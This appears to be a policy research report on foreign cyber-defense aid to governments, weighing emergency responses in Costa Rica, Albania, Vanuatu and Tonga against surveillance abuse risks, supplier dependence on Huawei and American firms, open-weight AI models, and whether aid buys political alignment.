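The number of known scandals is a poor guide to how common abuse is, because nobody knows how many programs there have been or what share of the abusive ones outsiders expose. Suppose there have been 1,000 comparable programs and outsiders have exposed five as abusive. If they expose half of all abusive programs, about ten were abusive, or 1 percent. If they expose only one in twenty, about 100 were abusive, or 10 percent.

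Selection bias also weakens the lesson about shared mandates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. If most governments organize cyber defense this way, we should expect to find shared mandates among the abusers whether or not sharing a mandate causes abuse. Testing whether it does would require comparing agencies that both spy and defend with agencies that only defend, including those that never made the news. There are still good reasons to prefer a purely defensive agency, which has fewer uses for a monitoring tool and less practice at spying, but they come more from theory than from these cases.

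The kinds of abuse that come to light are probably unusual too. Spyware leaves traces on the victim's device, where a laboratory can find them, and many of Ethiopia's known targets lived abroad, where they could safely ask for help. If a minister searched staff email logs for a leaker, the only evidence would be in the ministry's own records, so this kind of abuse could be common without outsiders hearing of it.

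## Cases of emergency help after large cyberattacks

Donors have also helped governments just after cyberattacks disabled their computers. This help usually has a clear purpose, such as restoring tax payments, passport checks or hospital records. These cases became known because of the attacks rather than later scandals, so they are less skewed toward abuse than the cases from Serbia or Ethiopia.

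### Costa Rica and the 2022 ransomware attacks

The criminal group Conti broke into Costa Rican government systems on April 11, 2022, and disabled the finance ministry's tax and customs services. The technology ministry, which runs the national CERT, learned of the attack on April 17, when it saw Conti boasting on the dark web (Lostri and Wood, 2023, *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response*). By then, the finance ministry had been dealing with the attack for days. The attack damaged 27 government bodies, nine of them severely.

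The technology ministry quickly asked Spain, the United States and Israel for help. Under an existing agreement, Spain donated 100,000 licenses for a tool that blocks ransomware and sent a technical team. The Record reported that Cisco and Microsoft gave free tools, Israel provided intelligence, and the first American help came from an FBI team. By May 8, when a new president took office, officials thought they had the attack under control.

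On May 31, a related group called Hive attacked the social security fund, using passwords stolen earlier. Evidently nobody had changed them, despite the help of foreign experts and licenses. Local reports said the attack hit 759 of the fund's 1,500 servers. The fund shut down its digital health records, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. Jorge Mora Flores, the technology ministry's former director of digital governance, told Lostri and Wood that the change of government had broken up the response teams and given the criminals an opening.

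The government had spent more than $24 million on the response by June 2022. Estimates of the losses from delayed trade range from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days. Eight months after the attack, some systems were still down.

In March 2023, the United States promised Costa Rica another $25 million. Most of it was for a security operations center in the technology ministry, and the rest for training, hardware and software licenses, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023).

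Costa Rica's defenses are better now. Before the Conti attack, three people handled the state's cybersecurity during weekday office hours. The ministry now has 21 specialists working around the clock, as Pacheco reported in *Micitt* (2026). They sometimes warn other countries, and the Dominican Republic has blocked attacks that Costa Rica had detected minutes earlier. The ministry handled 35 incidents in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 15 in all of 2025, which could be due to more attacks or better detection. None of the 2026 incidents paralyzed an institution.

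Costa Rica's cyber defenses still have large gaps. The ministry monitors "very few" of the country's 84 municipalities, some of which have no IT staff. When attackers hit an unmonitored one, the specialists can only investigate afterward. The country still has no cybersecurity law.

### Albania and how a hunt forward mission works

On July 15, 2022, attackers destroyed Albanian government data and disrupted public services. American investigators blamed Iran. The Middle East Institute's *Iran's Balkan front* reports that the intruders had entered the network about 14 months earlier, and that the security firm Mandiant thought they wanted revenge on Albania for sheltering an Iranian opposition group. In September, a second attack hit the system that Albania uses to check passports and look up fugitives.

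American officials had been in Albania for weeks by September 7, 2022, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack against Albania* (2022). After the second attack, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, sent about two dozen people for three months, as The Record reported in *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania* (2023). The United States also gave Albania $25 million in February 2023.

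U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) describes how these "hunt forward" missions work:

1. The host government invites the team, chooses which networks it may search and gives it access.
2. The team travels to the country and works beside the host's own staff.
3. Together they look for intruders that the host's defenses have missed, and watch how those intruders operate.
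4. The team tells the host what it found, including weak points in the network. Removing the intruders is the host's job.
5. If the host agrees, the team takes its findings home and shares them with American agencies and companies, which can then block the same methods.

By March 2023, teams had gone to 22 countries and searched nearly 70 networks.

The host gets help from experts it probably couldn't hire, and some reassurance. The head of Albania's state IT agency said the mission "made us feel safe" by confirming that the agency had responded correctly. But the quotation comes from Cyber Command's own press release, so it is weak evidence that the mission worked. The American accounts also date from March 2023, too soon to show whether the intruders stayed out.

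A visiting team learns about the host's networks as well as about the attackers. To find an intruder, it usually needs to know how a network is laid out, which accounts have administrator powers and what normal traffic looks like. The same information would help anyone who wanted to spy on the host later. Cyber Command says findings leave only with permission, but doesn't say whether the host can check what the team copies. Its spokesperson declined to tell The Record how many Albanian networks the team had examined, or what kind. If those networks included the passport system, the team could have seen records of people's travel. The host's best protection is its right to choose which networks the team examines, along with staff who understand what the team is doing.

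A visiting team's findings can also serve the foreign policy of the government that sent it. In November 2024, a joint review with the US military found the espionage group Flax Typhoon in Paraguayan government networks, according to U.S. Southern Command's *U.S. Strengthens Cybersecurity Partnership with Paraguay* (2024). The next month, Costa Rica and the US embassy announced that a similar review had found China-based criminal groups in Costa Rica's telecoms systems. China's embassy called this defamation, as The Tico Times reported in *Costa Rica and U.S. Jointly Identify Alleged Cyber Intrusions from China* (2024).

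The finding may well be correct, but a government that needs foreign experts to find intruders will also have trouble checking whether those experts blame the right party. The review can't have prompted Costa Rica's restrictions on Chinese 5G suppliers, though, because the government had imposed them more than a year earlier.

### Vanuatu and Tonga

Vanuatu's government lost its email, websites and internet phone service on November 6, 2022. Officials may have missed a week of warning signs because they blamed earlier faults on bad weather. The government paid its employees late, citizens couldn't pay taxes, and court records disappeared. Hospitals postponed and then canceled operations, according to Islands Business' *Vanuatu ransomware attack a lesson for others*. Staff kept working with paper and personal Gmail accounts.

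Australian specialists were helping to rebuild the network by November 14. The prime minister said on November 30 that 70 percent of the servers were running again. NSCS's *Cyber Security in Vanuatu*, a Vanuatu government paper, says the shutdown lasted "over 11 days", while Islands Business says the rebuilding took several months. Both could be right if the 11 days cover only the total outage. None of these accounts gives the full cost.

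Shortly after the attack, Australia and Vanuatu signed a security agreement that covers information sharing, joint responses to cyber incidents and help with criminal investigations. The two countries had already worked together on cybersecurity, so the agreement wasn't simply a result of the emergency visit.

Tonga got help faster. Its health ministry discovered a ransomware attack on the national health information system on June 15, 2025, and Australian experts arrived four days later, according to The Record's *Tonga Ministry of Health hit with cyberattack*. In March 2026, an investigation by Australia, New Zealand and Tonga identified a suspect, according to Kaniva Tonga's *Joint Australia NZ probe identifies Roman Khubov in Tonga health ransomware attack* (2026).

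Kaniva Tonga reported that the Australians restored the health system from backups and that Tonga refused to pay the $1 million ransom. The attackers, a criminal group called INC Ransom, then leaked stolen data, which the backups could not prevent.

As in Albania, those who helped also benefited. Australia, New Zealand and Tonga's CERT later published a joint warning about the group. The warning, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *INC Ransom Affiliate Model Enabling Targeting of Critical Networks*, covers threats to Australian and New Zealand networks as well as those of Pacific islands.

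Tonga's defenses still looked weak just after the attack. In *Tonga cybersecurity attack wake-up call for Pacific, warns expert* (RNZ, 2025), Siosaia Vaipuna, a former head of the country's cybersecurity agency, said that internet use in the region was growing faster than awareness of online safety.

### Costa Rica's aid moves toward investigation

I know of no report that Costa Rica used its emergency tools against citizens. But some of its newer aid has more potential for abuse.

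A project funded by the European Union is equipping a laboratory for digital forensics and "cyber intelligence" that Costa Rica's technology ministry shares with the judicial police (OIJ) and the civilian intelligence service (DIS). The laboratory's tools can analyze social networks and mobile devices, according to *Costa Rica strengthens its capabilities against cyber threats* (2026) by FIAP, the Spanish agency that runs the project. Staff from all three bodies took courses in forensics and "cyber surveillance" from the Spanish cyber center that sent a team to help in 2022. The first equipment arrived by March 2026, according to FIAP's *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026).

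This may be harmless. "Cyber surveillance" could mean watching the dark web for stolen passwords, and the laboratory does monitor the dark web. Costa Rica also needs forensics to investigate ransomware gangs. But the arrangement gives an intelligence service and a police force access to the same tools and a real-time data-sharing network, and in Serbia, phones in police custody ended up with the intelligence agency's spyware on them.

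The United States is also funding a second operations center, in the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. U.S. Southern Command's *Gen. Richardson visits Costa Rica* (2023) puts the cost at $9.8 million over three years and says the center should open by 2026. Costa Rica could become a useful test of whether the choice of agency matters, since the same donor is paying for one center in a civilian technology ministry and another in a security ministry.

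Outsiders may struggle to see the results. In August 2026, President Laura Fernández's government declared many security records state secrets, including the DIS's budgets, suppliers and contracts (The Tico Times, *Costa Rica Seals Security Contracts as "Operation Pegasus" Remark Goes Unexplained*, 2026). The government says that publishing these details would help organized crime, which has reportedly infiltrated the police. Four of five lawyers who reviewed the decree considered it clearly unconstitutional.

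The title refers to a remark by a governing-party lawmaker, who mentioned a "Pegasus operation" in a debate about the decree. Pegasus is also the name of Israeli spyware. She denied that the operation had anything to do with surveillance but wouldn't say what it was, and nobody has produced evidence that Costa Rica owns the spyware.

The government has since amended two articles of the decree, according to La Nación's *Laura Fernández reforma el decreto sobre secreto de Estado en seguridad*. The constitutional court has agreed to hear a challenge to the decree, as Grupo de Diarios América reported in *Sala Constitucional da curso a acción presentada por abogado sancarleño contra decreto* (2026).

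Journalists used open records to learn that the OIJ had spent nearly $700,000 on Cellebrite's phone-unlocking technology in September 2025, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica's OIJ Invests in Israeli Technology to Unlock Seized Phones* (2026). Under the decree as first published, they couldn't have learned of a similar purchase by the DIS.

### Why these cases look better

I think the main reason is that the emergency tools were narrower. A ransomware blocker or a rebuilt mail server does little to help the police find dissidents, while the phone-unlocking tools sent to Serbia needed no modification to copy an activist's messages.

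| Aid | Main tools or service | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Ransomware blocker, technical team | Technology ministry and attacked agencies |
| Albania, 2022 | Search for intruders | Civilian IT and cybersecurity agencies |
| Vanuatu, 2022 | Rebuilt servers and network | Whole government |
| Serbia, 2019 | Phone unlocking | Interior ministry |
| Costa Rica, 2026 | Phone and social media analysis | Technology ministry, judicial police and intelligence service |

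Costa Rica's 2026 laboratory resembles the Serbian aid more than the help Costa Rica received in 2022. If the laboratory stays free of scandal, the reason can't be that its tools are narrow, and courts and journalists would deserve more of the credit.

Costa Rica's courts and prosecutors have some record of acting against surveillance. Besides the 2020 raid on the presidential offices, the Supreme Court ruled against police who had spied on a journalist, according to The Tico Times' *Supreme Court says police spying on Costa Rican journalist was unconstitutional* (2014). Prosecutors have also investigated a complaint that a secret group run from the presidency spied on politicians and judges, Centroamérica360 (2024) reported. The complaint alleges that the group followed people in government vehicles. It has no known link to cyber aid, but it suggests that even a country with fairly strong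 courts may have officials who want to spy on opponents. Without similar evidence about courts in Albania, Vanuatu and Tonga, the good outcomes there can't be attributed to such institutions.

Short visits may also help, because they give foreign teams less time to become part of a spying operation. Cyber Command's team left Albania after three months, whereas Project Raven's Americans worked in the UAE for years and Huawei's technicians had desks inside Ugandan and Zambian security offices. But a team that leaves quickly also has less chance of noticing a spying operation, and whatever it installed stays behind.

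Another possible reason is that nobody has looked very hard. Reporters covered the attacks and the arrival of foreign experts, but it is much harder to track what a ministry later does with its monitoring tools. The accounts of the Albanian, Vanuatuan and Tongan responses mention no misuse, but most are official statements or early news reports, written by people with little reason or time to look for it. None of them describes forensic tests like those Amnesty ran in Serbia.

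Even if four programs had led to no known scandals, that would be weak evidence that such programs rarely lead to abuse. Suppose half of all emergency programs eventually led to abuse and outsiders discovered half of those cases. Each program would then have a 25 percent chance of producing a known scandal, and the chance that four programs produced none would be about 32 percent (0.75⁴).

### Weaker states and the use of AI

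None of these four countries is among the most fragile. Costa Rica had foreign partners to call on, more than $24 million of its own to spend, and enough skilled people to staff a permanent office. Making emergency help work would be much harder in Somalia, Iraq or Haiti.

A hunt forward mission would probably work less well in such a state. The team leaves the intruders for the host to remove, so its report is of little use to a ministry without engineers. Letting the host choose the networks is also riskier when the government is fighting some of its own citizens. A ruler could send the team to a network used by a rival regional government and learn its weak points from the team's report. Donors could respond to the lack of engineers by staying longer, but would then take on some of the risks seen in Uganda and Zambia.

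Preparation might help more than a faster rescue, but at the panel recorded by Digital Watch, Ram Mohan, an executive at the internet company Identity Digital, said it is harder to fund than crisis response. Costa Rica got its $25 million after the Conti attack, when its government had already spent about as much on the response. Tonga, by contrast, already had backups when the Australians arrived.

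None of these accounts describes responders using AI tools, even in Tonga in 2025. In November 2026, Costa Rica's cybersecurity director, Gezer Molina, described AI as a tool for attackers. His ministry hasn't confirmed an AI-assisted attack in the country but presumes that many attackers already use AI. The closest case it has found is an attack on a municipality, in which automated processes exploited the same flaw across government systems.

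AI could still speed up the third step of a hunt forward mission, the search for intruders, much as it helped Hugging Face work through its logs. A faster search might have helped Albania, where the intruders went unnoticed for over a year. It would have helped Vanuatu less, because Vanuatu needed to rebuild its servers.

A hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, would also change what the helper learns. On a hunt forward mission, the host country can let the team search a network but refuse to let it take the findings home. With a hosted model, the logs have to leave the country before the search can begin. A country that wanted to keep its logs at home could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, but it would need engineers who could do this during an emergency.

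## Contracts, aid cuts and voting records as evidence of dependence and alignment

Emergency teams usually leave within months, but a loan or service contract can last for decades. A government that relies on a foreign supplier may lack money, skills, control of its own data, or the political freedom to choose another. The table gives an example of each form of dependence.

| Form of dependence | Western supplier | Chinese supplier |
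| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial: the recipient cannot pay for the system itself | Albania and Moldova lost IBM's help when the United States stopped paying | Kenya borrowed from a Chinese state bank to pay Huawei |
| Technical: the recipient cannot run or repair the system | Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight in June 2026 | Huawei took on the upkeep of Nairobi's police cameras and radio network |
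| Informational: the supplier can see the data | Anthropic normally retains data from users of its cyber tools | Geedge staff could log in to some clients' filtering systems |
| Political: the supplier's government can attach conditions | The United Arab Emirates limited its cooperation with China to get American chips | Some Chinese state loans can fall due if the borrower breaks off diplomatic relations |

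The political examples were explicit bargains. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its work with China in return for a framework to build a huge AI campus. *How China Lends* (Gelpern and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 Chinese loan contracts and found that those from the China Development Bank treated a break in diplomatic relations as a default. Neither example involved cyber defense, and the UAE's wealth gave it more choice than a fragile state would have.

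### Loans and maintenance in Kenya

Financial dependence can make technical dependence harder to escape, as in Konza, Kenya's planned technology city. Huawei and Kenya's technology ministry proposed a data center and smart city project there in 2017, and Huawei's commercial contract dates from June of that year, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*. The project included a government cloud, a traffic system and a safe city system. In April 2019, the Export-Import Bank of China agreed to lend Kenya RMB 1.225 billion, then about $180 million, to pay for it. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the financing as tied to buying Huawei equipment.

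The loan was cheap. Kenya pays 2 percent interest and had seven years before its first repayment, which fell due in March 2026. AidData estimates that these terms make the loan equivalent to a gift of about 56 percent of its value. A commercial bank would almost certainly have charged more. Kenya also got a working data center, whose first phase opened in 2020.

But the last repayment isn't due until September 2038, and few servers last that long. If Kenya draws the whole loan and repays it in equal half-yearly installments, it will repay roughly RMB 95 million of principal a year. Kenya would owe this even if it replaced Huawei, so switching suppliers early would mean paying for two systems at once. The actual payments may differ because Kenya later restructured some of its debts, including this one.

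After terrorists attacked Nairobi's Westgate shopping center in 2013, the government brought in Huawei and the Kenyan phone company Safaricom to create a police surveillance network. According to Domino Theory, Huawei had to both build and maintain 116 mobile base stations, 7,000 handheld terminals, 1,800 cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and two data centers.

Similar packages are common. Semafor reported that researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies found that 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking. In a typical arrangement, a $250 million Chinese loan might require the buyer to use Hikvision cameras and a command center that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, according to Nyabiage in the South China Morning Post.

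How hard it would be to leave depends less on the size of these loans than on who holds the administrator passwords, what repairs cost once the first contract ends, and whether another company can read the stored data. Governments seldom publish these terms.

Western aid can steer purchases too. USAID, the American aid agency, paid for programs that helped countries buy American instead of Chinese telecoms equipment, according to The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* (2025). A grant leaves no debt, so the recipient can change suppliers more easily later, but it still needs someone to maintain the equipment.

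### When a sovereignty project deepens dependence

Suppliers often sell data centers like Konza's as a route to digital sovereignty, meaning national control over data, networks and computing. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) draws on research in Kenya to argue that such projects can deepen the dependence they are supposed to end. The data stay in the country, but the government still needs foreign money, machines and expertise to use them. Jili's *Digital Infrastructure, China, and the Reorganization of Dependency* calls this "operational dependency", in which a state can deploy a system without fully controlling it.

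Jili traces the problem to market reforms that preceded Huawei's involvement. In the mid-1990s, Kenya's state telephone company was in serious financial trouble, but it ran more than 180 exchanges and about 4,400 kilometers of microwave links. The reforms, supported by the World Bank and Western donors, then moved the state from building networks to licensing and buying them, an arrangement Huawei later took advantage of.

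Jili's most surprising example is training in AI and cybersecurity, which brings foreign technology companies into public institutions and, Jili argues, prepares Kenyans mostly for the less valuable jobs in the digital economy. That is a fair criticism of training as an economic strategy, but I think it goes too far for cyber defense, because an administrator who can rebuild a server without calling the supplier reduces technical dependence. Costa Rica's 21 specialists don't own the technology they use, but they can respond to an alert in the middle of the night.

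In the African Business article *Building AI on African terms*, Jili accepts local storage as a legitimate safeguard for sensitive security, health and electoral data, but objects to treating a server's location as proof of control.

This research explains well how dependence can grow, but it is a history of one country and doesn't measure whether Kenya depends on suppliers more than it would have without Huawei. Kenya might otherwise have come to depend on American cloud services. The same pattern appears with American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 percent of "sovereign AI" projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

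### The African Union headquarters

The best-known allegation that a supplier took a recipient's data concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and a Chinese company built. In January 2018, the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. every night for five years. Its unnamed sources said technicians noticed the transfers in January 2017 and that the African Union then replaced its servers.

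China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the African Union Commission, said the allegations were false, and Huawei, which had supplied some of the equipment, denied that its technology had leaked data.

I know of no published network records that could settle the matter. Large transfers at night could be theft, backups or remote maintenance. The African Union's denial carries some weight because its own staff ran the building, though the organization also had reason not to offend a major funder. The allegation is plausible, but it shouldn't count as an established case.

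### What stopped when American aid stopped

Dependence on a supplier is hard to see until the supply stops. In early 2025, the United States dismantled USAID and ended most of its programs, mainly for reasons of domestic politics. Few recipients had caused this or had time to prepare, so the cuts are a better test of dependence than most.

The Cipher Brief counted more than a dozen canceled cybersecurity programs worth over $175 million. One IBM contract accounted for more than half of that amount. It helped Albania, Moldova, Azerbaijan, Kosovo and other countries train specialists and protect critical infrastructure. Washington Technology's *IBM contract for overseas cyber assistance canned amid USAID shutdown* (2025) puts the contract at $95 million over five years, so IBM may already have spent some of the money. Albania lost this help less than three years after Iran's attack.

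USAID had committed more than $200 million to Ukraine's cybersecurity over about five years, The Japan Times reported. After the US cut aid, planned equipment failed to arrive and some projects stopped midway, according to dev.ua's *US cuts cybersecurity aid to Ukraine*, which cites Bloomberg. A project to protect the electric grid also ended, but the State Department kept one program for Ukraine's government and critical infrastructure.

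The clearest cases of systems becoming unavailable come from outside cyber aid. *A Year After USAID* (Powell and Badiee, 2026) reports that Kenya and Zambia temporarily lost access to critical health data systems. In Ethiopia, livestock information systems and programs that monitor diseases passing from animals to people were suspended. A donor-funded security monitoring service run by a contractor could stop in the same way.

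I know of no study that measured whether attackers succeeded more often in countries that lost cyber aid. The effect would be hard to measure because canceling training weakens defenses gradually, as staff leave and aren't replaced, and attacks were already rising. The cuts show that projects depended on American money, but they don't yet show how much those projects had improved security.

The cuts also made human rights violations harder to document, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which used cases from 16 countries to examine their effects on digital security, the media and justice. Journalists, campaign groups and researchers uncovered most of the known surveillance abuses in Serbia and Ethiopia. If a donor cuts aid to both a police force and local watchdogs, the police may keep the equipment they already have while fewer people check how they use it.

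### Whether other suppliers filled the gap

Many officials expected China to benefit. *The Cyber Conundrum* (Iyengar, 2026) quotes David Koh, the head of Singapore's cybersecurity agency, warning that "someone else will take the narrative" if Washington stopped showing up. Almost no American officials had attended that year's meeting of an international anti-ransomware group that the United States had founded. The Cipher Brief reported that the freeze also held up a plan to advise other governments on safe suppliers of undersea cables, which would have helped limit China's role in building them.

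There is little evidence that the weakest states quickly found new suppliers. The German development bank KfW (2026) tracked how African governments reacted to the aid cuts, including their efforts to find other foreign money. The governments most dependent on aid reacted least, which KfW attributes to tight budgets and weak planning capacity. The study covers aid of every kind, and it may have missed security deals that were secret or still under negotiation. But it suggests that a fragile state can't always turn to China as easily as Iraq moved between the United States and Iran.

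The United States has since withdrawn from some of the bodies that coordinate this work. A presidential memorandum of January 7, 2026, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, ordered agencies to leave the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise "as soon as possible", confirming earlier reports of the withdrawal. The forum matches countries that need cyber help with donors and experts, and has more than 260 members and partners.

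A former president of the forum writes in Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* that the United States had paid for coordination in the Western Balkans, the Pacific and Southeast Asia, and predicts that some countries will turn to Russia or China. The writer helped found the forum, made the prediction within weeks of the order, and doesn't name a country that has switched.

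The same memorandum withdrew the United States from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that opposes internet shutdowns and excessive surveillance. The coalition had published recommendations on how cybersecurity laws affect human rights, so recipient governments now face slightly weaker organized pressure over such laws.

Many of the officials Iyengar interviewed cautioned against alarm. Agencies still cooperated on daily operations, and one European official cared more about what partners could do than about who held which title. That view is reasonable for Europe, which has its own agencies and money, but Moldova had more to lose from the end of one contract.

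### Losing a model overnight

Aid usually ends over weeks or months, but access to a hosted AI model can end in hours, as it did for users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US order. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the order followed another company's claim that it could bypass Mythos's safeguards.

Woodward and Rogoyski explain that customers who bought access through large cloud companies also lost the models, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* describes a fraud team at a financial company and a public helpline project that had the models on a Friday and lost them by Saturday. These examples look hypothetical, since the article names no organization. I know of no documented failure at a fragile state's CERT, which may only mean that few were using the models.

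On June 26, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, and wider international access to Fable returned on July 1. A government that can restore service to some customers first can reward those aligned with it. However, allies had no exemption at the start, and the order was apparently a hurried response to a security worry, so the episode is weak evidence of a plan to gain influence.

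No Chinese supplier of cyber defense has made a withdrawal as sudden or as public as these two, so dependence on American suppliers is easier to see than dependence on Chinese ones. We would learn more about Kenya's dependence on Huawei if the company's engineers left Nairobi for three weeks than we can from any loan agreement.

### Whether open-weight models reduce dependence

Open-weight models do most to reduce political and informational dependence, because a ministry can keep running its own copy and store its logs in the country even if the developer or its government withdraws support. They do less to reduce dependence on outside money and skills.

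The largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing each in half a byte takes 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 specialized chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes more memory. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for its own infrastructure to run models for government and critical services, plus tens of millions each year to test the models and train staff.

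One ministry could spend far less, because sorting logs, ranking patches and reviewing code often don't need the strongest model, and a smaller one may run on a single server. The finance ministry in the earlier example, with its three engineers, should probably start with a smaller model. It would still have to import the chips and would need reliable electricity. In Nigeria, only about a quarter of the installed generating capacity is available, according to Gorsky's *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026).

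Staffing may be the tighter limit. Gorsky cites 2023 estimates of 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States. Per person, the United States had roughly 40 times as many. A ministry without engineers might need a foreign contractor even to run its supposedly independent model.

Open-weight models are also still weaker at difficult cyber work. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The test measured attack skills, but defenders need many of the same skills to find weaknesses first. The gap may be smaller for ordinary defenders, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which sometimes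 block defenders' requests, as Hugging Face found.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a downloaded copy creates much less dependence than a Chinese-hosted service, because it sends no data to China unless someone sets it up to do so and Beijing can't switch it off. A ministry would still have to trust that nobody had trained the model to behave badly in certain situations, which is hard to check. China could also stop its companies from releasing later versions.

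Washington could interfere as well. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies publicly defended open models in response to reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state should keep its own lawful copy of a model and the means to run it, rather than count on downloading it later. I think that's sensible, as long as the state also plans to replace the copy, since it will fall behind newer attackers.

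Limiting access to American models could push governments toward Chinese ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that tight restrictions without a supervised alternative will shift demand to providers outside Western rules. Suppliers also can't monitor a government that runs an open-weight model itself, so greater independence can make repression harder to detect. I'd accept that tradeoff more readily for a state with strong courts than for one whose interior ministry would run the model.

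### Whether aid buys agreement

Alignment is harder to measure than dependence, because donors often help governments that already agree with them. Suppose a recipient voted with its donor 60 percent of the time at the United Nations before it received aid and 66 percent afterward, while similar countries without aid went from 40 to 44 percent. The gap between the two groups grew from 20 points to 22, so the aid accounts for at most about 2 points. Comparing the groups only after the aid would suggest an effect of 22 points.

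*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) found that countries receiving more American military aid after the Cold War generally cooperated less with the United States. One explanation is reverse leverage, where a donor needs the recipient so badly that the recipient can ignore its wishes. Pakistan, for example, could take American aid and resist American demands because the United States needed Pakistani supply routes into Afghanistan.

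The causation might also run the other way, with Washington giving more aid to governments it is trying to win over. Sullivan, Tessman and Li found that countries that cooperated tended to receive less aid later, which fits this explanation. Their result counts against the simple idea that more aid buys more agreement, but it doesn't prove that aid makes governments defiant.

Sullivan and colleagues found that at least 179 of the UN's 193 members received some American security assistance over two decades. Researchers can therefore compare large amounts of aid with small ones, but they have almost no countries without aid to compare with recipients.

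Training may influence people in ways that money doesn't. Martinez Machain's *Exporting Influence* (2021) treats American training of foreign soldiers as a form of soft power, which changes what people want instead of paying or threatening them. A cyber course could have a similar effect on a small scale. An engineer who learned on Cisco or Huawei equipment may prefer it when writing the next tender, even if no government asks for that.

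Achinivu studied African countries from 2000 to 2020 and found that those more likely to spread norms to their neighbors were also more likely to receive Chinese technology and expertise for digital control. Achinivu argues that China chooses these countries to shape international rules in its favor.

That result concerns whom China supplies, not whether the supplies change anyone's position. Countries that influence their neighbors also tend to be large, with bigger budgets and more city streets to watch, so companies would seek them out for commercial reasons anyway. Tugendhat and Voo's finding that Chinese loans barely predicted support for China's internet proposal suggests that even if Beijing does choose customers for their influence, it may not get much in return.

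American officials also have a commercial aim. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to "push the clean American tech stack" to counter Chinese surveillance exports, Iyengar reported. Countries may align with a supplier more readily in procurement than in UN votes, because the supplier can pay for the equipment it wants them to choose.

### Costa Rica's 5G rule

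In August 2023, Costa Rica limited its 5G mobile networks to suppliers from countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime. China hasn't joined, so the rule shut out Huawei. The United States had promised Costa Rica $25 million in cyber aid five months earlier.

The security argument for restricting Huawei is serious. The company that supplies a mobile network also updates and often maintains it, and could use that access to copy traffic or shut down service. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. A small country can't inspect every software update, so it may be safer to avoid a supplier whose government could order an attack.

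The treaty is a crude way to apply that argument, though. A government that joins agrees to help foreign police investigate cybercrime, which has little bearing on whether a company's equipment is safe. The rule also excluded South Korea's Samsung, because South Korea hadn't joined either. The 2022 ransomware attacks don't directly support the rule, since criminals carried them out without needing help from a Chinese supplier.

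The aid may have led Costa Rica to adopt the rule. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient in Carter and Carter's data, so it hadn't always avoided Huawei, and the rule was a real change of position. American pressure continued afterward. In 2025, the United States revoked the visas of several Costa Rican lawmakers who had opposed excluding Huawei, and the lawmakers linked the revocations to their opposition.

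But the order of events also fits other explanations. A new president had taken office during the ransomware crisis, and any government that had just lost its tax and health systems might have become more cautious about foreign technology. Costa Rica was also a longtime American partner, which helps explain why it received such generous aid.

Later aid to Costa Rica may have been a reward for agreeing with Washington on Huawei. The Cipher Brief reported that when Washington froze foreign assistance in early 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a waiver that allowed Costa Rica's cyber funding to continue. It credits lobbying by Costa Rican leaders as well as Rubio's intervention, and notes that the money came from a separate State Department fund. If Costa Rica's position on Huawei also helped, a study comparing aid and alignment after 2025 would find a correlation even if the aid had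 not changed anyone's position.

I think the United States probably influenced the rule, mainly because of the visas, but the public record can't show how much difference the $25 million made. Records of the negotiations would help, as would a comparison with Latin American governments that suffered similar attacks and received no such aid. If the United States cut the aid and Costa Rica kept excluding Huawei, that would suggest its government believed the security argument.

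## How government vetting, export controls and sanctions have performed

The United States pressed Costa Rica to keep a foreign supplier out. Governments also have rules meant to keep their own aid and their companies' products away from people who would abuse them. Most of the evidence on these rules shows whether officials followed a procedure or whether a company changed its business. It seldom measures repression, so the grades in the last column are low.

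| Safeguard | Best test so far | Result | Evidence that it reduces repression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting of units that receive aid | Audits of American practice | Officials applied the rules unevenly | Weak |
| Human rights training | Survey experiment with 270 Liberian soldiers | Support for human rights fell when soldiers heard about an order to stop protests | Weak, because it measured attitudes only |
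| Assessment before approval | Review of 20 EU-funded actions | Proper assessments were mostly missing | None yet |
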